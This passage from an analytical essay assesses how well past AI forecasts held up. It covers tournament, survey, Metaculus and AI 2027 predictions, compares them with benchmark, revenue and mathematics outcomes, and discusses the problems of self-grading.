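That is modest evidence that some expertise lasts for decades. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that seldom change, which makes long forecasts easier. The arrival of a new technology is a change, so a forecaster cannot predict it well by assuming things will stay as they are.

### The 2022 tournament

AI forecasts made since 2022 have the advantage of stated probabilities and clear questions. The Forecasting Research Institute has compared the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's 38 settled questions with the outcomes. Besides the International Mathematical Olympiad, they included three tests of AI: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). The figures below are the probabilities each group gave to the results that AI achieved:

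| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold medal by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results depend on how fast AI improved in general, so they are closer to a single surprise than to four separate mistakes. The Olympiad question also has the bias toward surprisingly early arrivals, because it asked for the year of the first gold medal and would still be unsettled if AI had not won one.

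The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but not overall. Across all the settled questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be chance. On clean energy, the experts made larger errors. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts did better on AI and worse on energy because they expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields.

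Both groups easily outperformed educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat the simple methods of assuming no change or extending the current trend. These methods had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat extending the trend. This agrees with the results for energy costs.

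### One-year forecasts and LEAP

People who already expected rapid AI progress did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey by AI Digest, in which 421 people forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The survey set fixed dates, so the surprisingly-early bias does not affect these results:

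| Quantity | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, research engineering (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
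| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Some respondents answered before OpenAI's o3 model had raised the starting scores on several tests. The median forecast was nearly exact on two tests, too low on two and too high on one. It was much further off on revenue and public concern, where there was less good data to extrapolate from. The starting figure for revenue was several months out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that, at the growth rates respondents were using, a correct figure would have raised the forecast only to about $19 billion.

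One respondent graded her own answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence and found that she, too, had been somewhat too optimistic about tests and not nearly optimistic enough about revenue. She noted that this goes against the usual belief that people overestimate how useful AI will be.

LEAP's forecasts from 2025 were mostly too slow. According to Todd, most participants expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time, but AI reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

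Todd himself had forecast a horizon of six hours, which seemed on track in October. He also forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, but it had already scored 40% a year before then and reached 94% by September 2026. He says he made two mistakes. He was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly scores rise in the middle of a test's range. If the trend is exponential at first, a score takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%.

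Todd's conclusion that almost everyone underestimated AI is too broad. The AI Digest respondents didn't, at least on tests, and most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now. Some of his evidence also has the surprisingly-early bias, because a forecast for the end of 2026 or 2030 is clearly too low if AI has already surpassed it, but can't be shown to be too high until that date. Todd thinks his own forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

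By contrast, public predictions by well-known people have tended to be too optimistic about the pace of progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled ones, of which only the Olympiad gold medal came true. The other four all overestimated how quickly AI would advance, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks "the loudest public predictions", so this sample may favour bold claims. Todd also finds that company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, and suggests that anything they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

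### Forecasts of AI in mathematics

Forecasts about mathematical research had the largest errors. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers were asked in a survey when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, their median answer was about 2054, some 28 years too late. Todd says AI has since solved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem on the equations for fluid flow, and hundreds of other important open problems. OpenAI produced the fluid flow solution in September 2026.

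The LEAP experts' 10% by 2027 was far closer, and there was a sensible argument for it. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. AI Impacts found that conjectures in general were settled at a rate of 0.59% a year, which implies about an 8% chance that anyone would settle one of the remaining six between September 2025 and the end of 2027. A forecaster relying on that rate would have put the chance of AI settling one even lower. The rate was misleading because AI had changed how mathematicians work.

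LEAP's participants disagreed about whether that change was coming. A quarter of the experts gave a probability of at least 50% by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Those with high forecasts often cited AI's success at the Olympiad and a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem. Those with low forecasts replied that Olympiad problems need only known techniques, while a Millennium problem would require new concepts or even a new kind of AI. Todd similarly thought AI might do well on hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, long before it had original ideas.

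Some forecasts may have been low for reasons that had little to do with AI's ability. The Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and many participants thought this made a positive result by 2027 almost impossible. If they were forecasting whether the prize would be awarded, they could still be right. A participant also pointed out that AI had to contribute something people probably could not have done without it, which is stricter than requiring it to help.

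Metaculus had several versions of the question, and their forecasts varied widely. *Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI* (isinlor, 2020) asked whether AI would solve the next Millennium Prize Problem, whenever that happened, and the community's estimate was 38% at some point after mid-November 2025. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (Metaculus, 2024) required the AI to work independently and the solution to appear in a peer-reviewed publication. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030. The Riemann proof doesn't clearly meet those conditions, because a mathematician worked on it with the AI, so this forecast remains open.

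An earlier version shows that a good score can reveal little. Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (2023) set a deadline of July 2025. AI had solved none by then, so the final forecast of 0.1% earned a near-perfect Brier score of 0.000001. Less than 17 months later, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. A forecaster who believed AI would never do such work could have earned the same score.

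### AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario describes one possible course of events in detail, so the AI Futures Project, which published it, grades it by pace. If a quantity rises by half as much as predicted, its progress is at 50% of the predicted pace. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at about 65%. In August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised this to between 70% and 90%.

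A few of the individual predictions show how uneven the record is:

| Prediction | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| An AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

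The overall grade depends on how the authors combine such results. In the first assessment, the average across categories was 58% to 66%, while the average across individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%. The authors preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered a less direct measure of progress than ability.

Part of the rise from 65% to the August range may also come from changes in what the authors counted. They dropped the predictions for mid-2025 test scores, on which the scenario had done badly, and those for computing power in late 2025. They also began to estimate AI's effect on research separately for public and internal models. One of the scenario's authors, in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, called this effect "more of an educated guess" than the other measures. It scored low largely because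 the authors had lowered their estimate of the starting point, which was how much AI was already helping in April 2025.

The error in the original timelines model makes its forecast of time horizons harder to grade. By early 2026, AI was improving at 1.04 times the pace that the authors say the model should have shown, but only 0.66 times the pace on the graph they published. A strict grader would use the published path.

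The scenario's qualitative predictions have done fairly well for 2025 and less well for 2026. It correctly predicted that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable, and increasingly useful for coding. It also predicted that in mid-2026 China's government would bring the country's AI projects together and give them priority in computing power, which has not happened. The largest quantitative error was in predicting public attention to AI, as measured by a survey. The authors think the survey may have been a poor measure, since AI seems much more prominent than it was a year ago.

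Even if events matched the scenario's pace exactly, that would not show that the authors' probabilities were well calibrated. They wrote the scenario around their most likely year, not their medians, and assigned no probability to its single path. The scenario does make errors easier to find early, because readers can check dozens of steps before the main milestone. In August, the authors judged that most measures were behind the scenario, but by November they believed that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of it.

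### Who did the grading

The people who made or organised these forecasts also did most of the grading. Todd graded his own forecasts, and the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027. Epoch AI analysed the AI Digest survey with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The Forecasting Research Institute runs both the tournament and LEAP, though it has no obvious reason to favour one group of participants over another.

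Self-grading matters less when the answer to a question is a number, because anyone can check a test score against a forecast of 40%. With a scenario, the grader has to decide which predictions count and what each one meant. In *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside reader judged AI 2027's predictions for mid-2025 to be only about a month late. That is more favorable than the authors' own assessment, so this comparison gives no sign that they were generous to themselves.

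Even an honest count of successes is hard to interpret without probabilities. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of the year-ahead predictions it made between 2018 and 2025, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A 48% success rate would be excellent if the predictions were long shots but poor if they were near-certainties. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) examines a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, and finds three major predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. "On track" is a judgement about the future, so all but one of these eight verdicts could still change.

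### Whether near-term skill carries over

Most of the settled forecasts looked ahead three years or less, but people want to know whom to trust about milestones that may be decades away. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy did not correlate with views on long-run risks. This is discouraging, but those risks were catastrophes, and the link might be stronger for arrival dates.

The AI Digest survey provides a more direct test. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 generally forecast higher test scores for 2025 than those who expected them later. The two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected the machines later did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance, so a year of results provides almost no evidence about which group is right about human-level AI.

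One reason is that people can agree about test scores and still disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, who expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. Much of their disagreement is about how far success on tests translates into the ability to do real work. If both expect AI to reach a certain score next year and it does, the result barely favors either view (the Bayes factor is close to 1). Questions about revenue, or about how much work AI does unaided, would distinguish their views better, and the survey's respondents did worst on those questions.

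The mathematical forecasts show that someone who forecasts better than others on one question may not do so on a related one. Todd was more optimistic than most LEAP participants about FrontierMath and was closer to the truth, but he gave AI a slightly lower probability of solving a Millennium problem than the median expert did. His more accurate forecast for the test did not help him with the harder milestone, because he misjudged the size of the gap between them.

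More evidence will come in 2030, when the next group of tournament questions resolves, including one on whether Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Researchers will then be able to check whether the participants who were most accurate after two or three years were also the most accurate after eight. Those results will still come about 20 years before the milestones that participants expected around the middle of the century.
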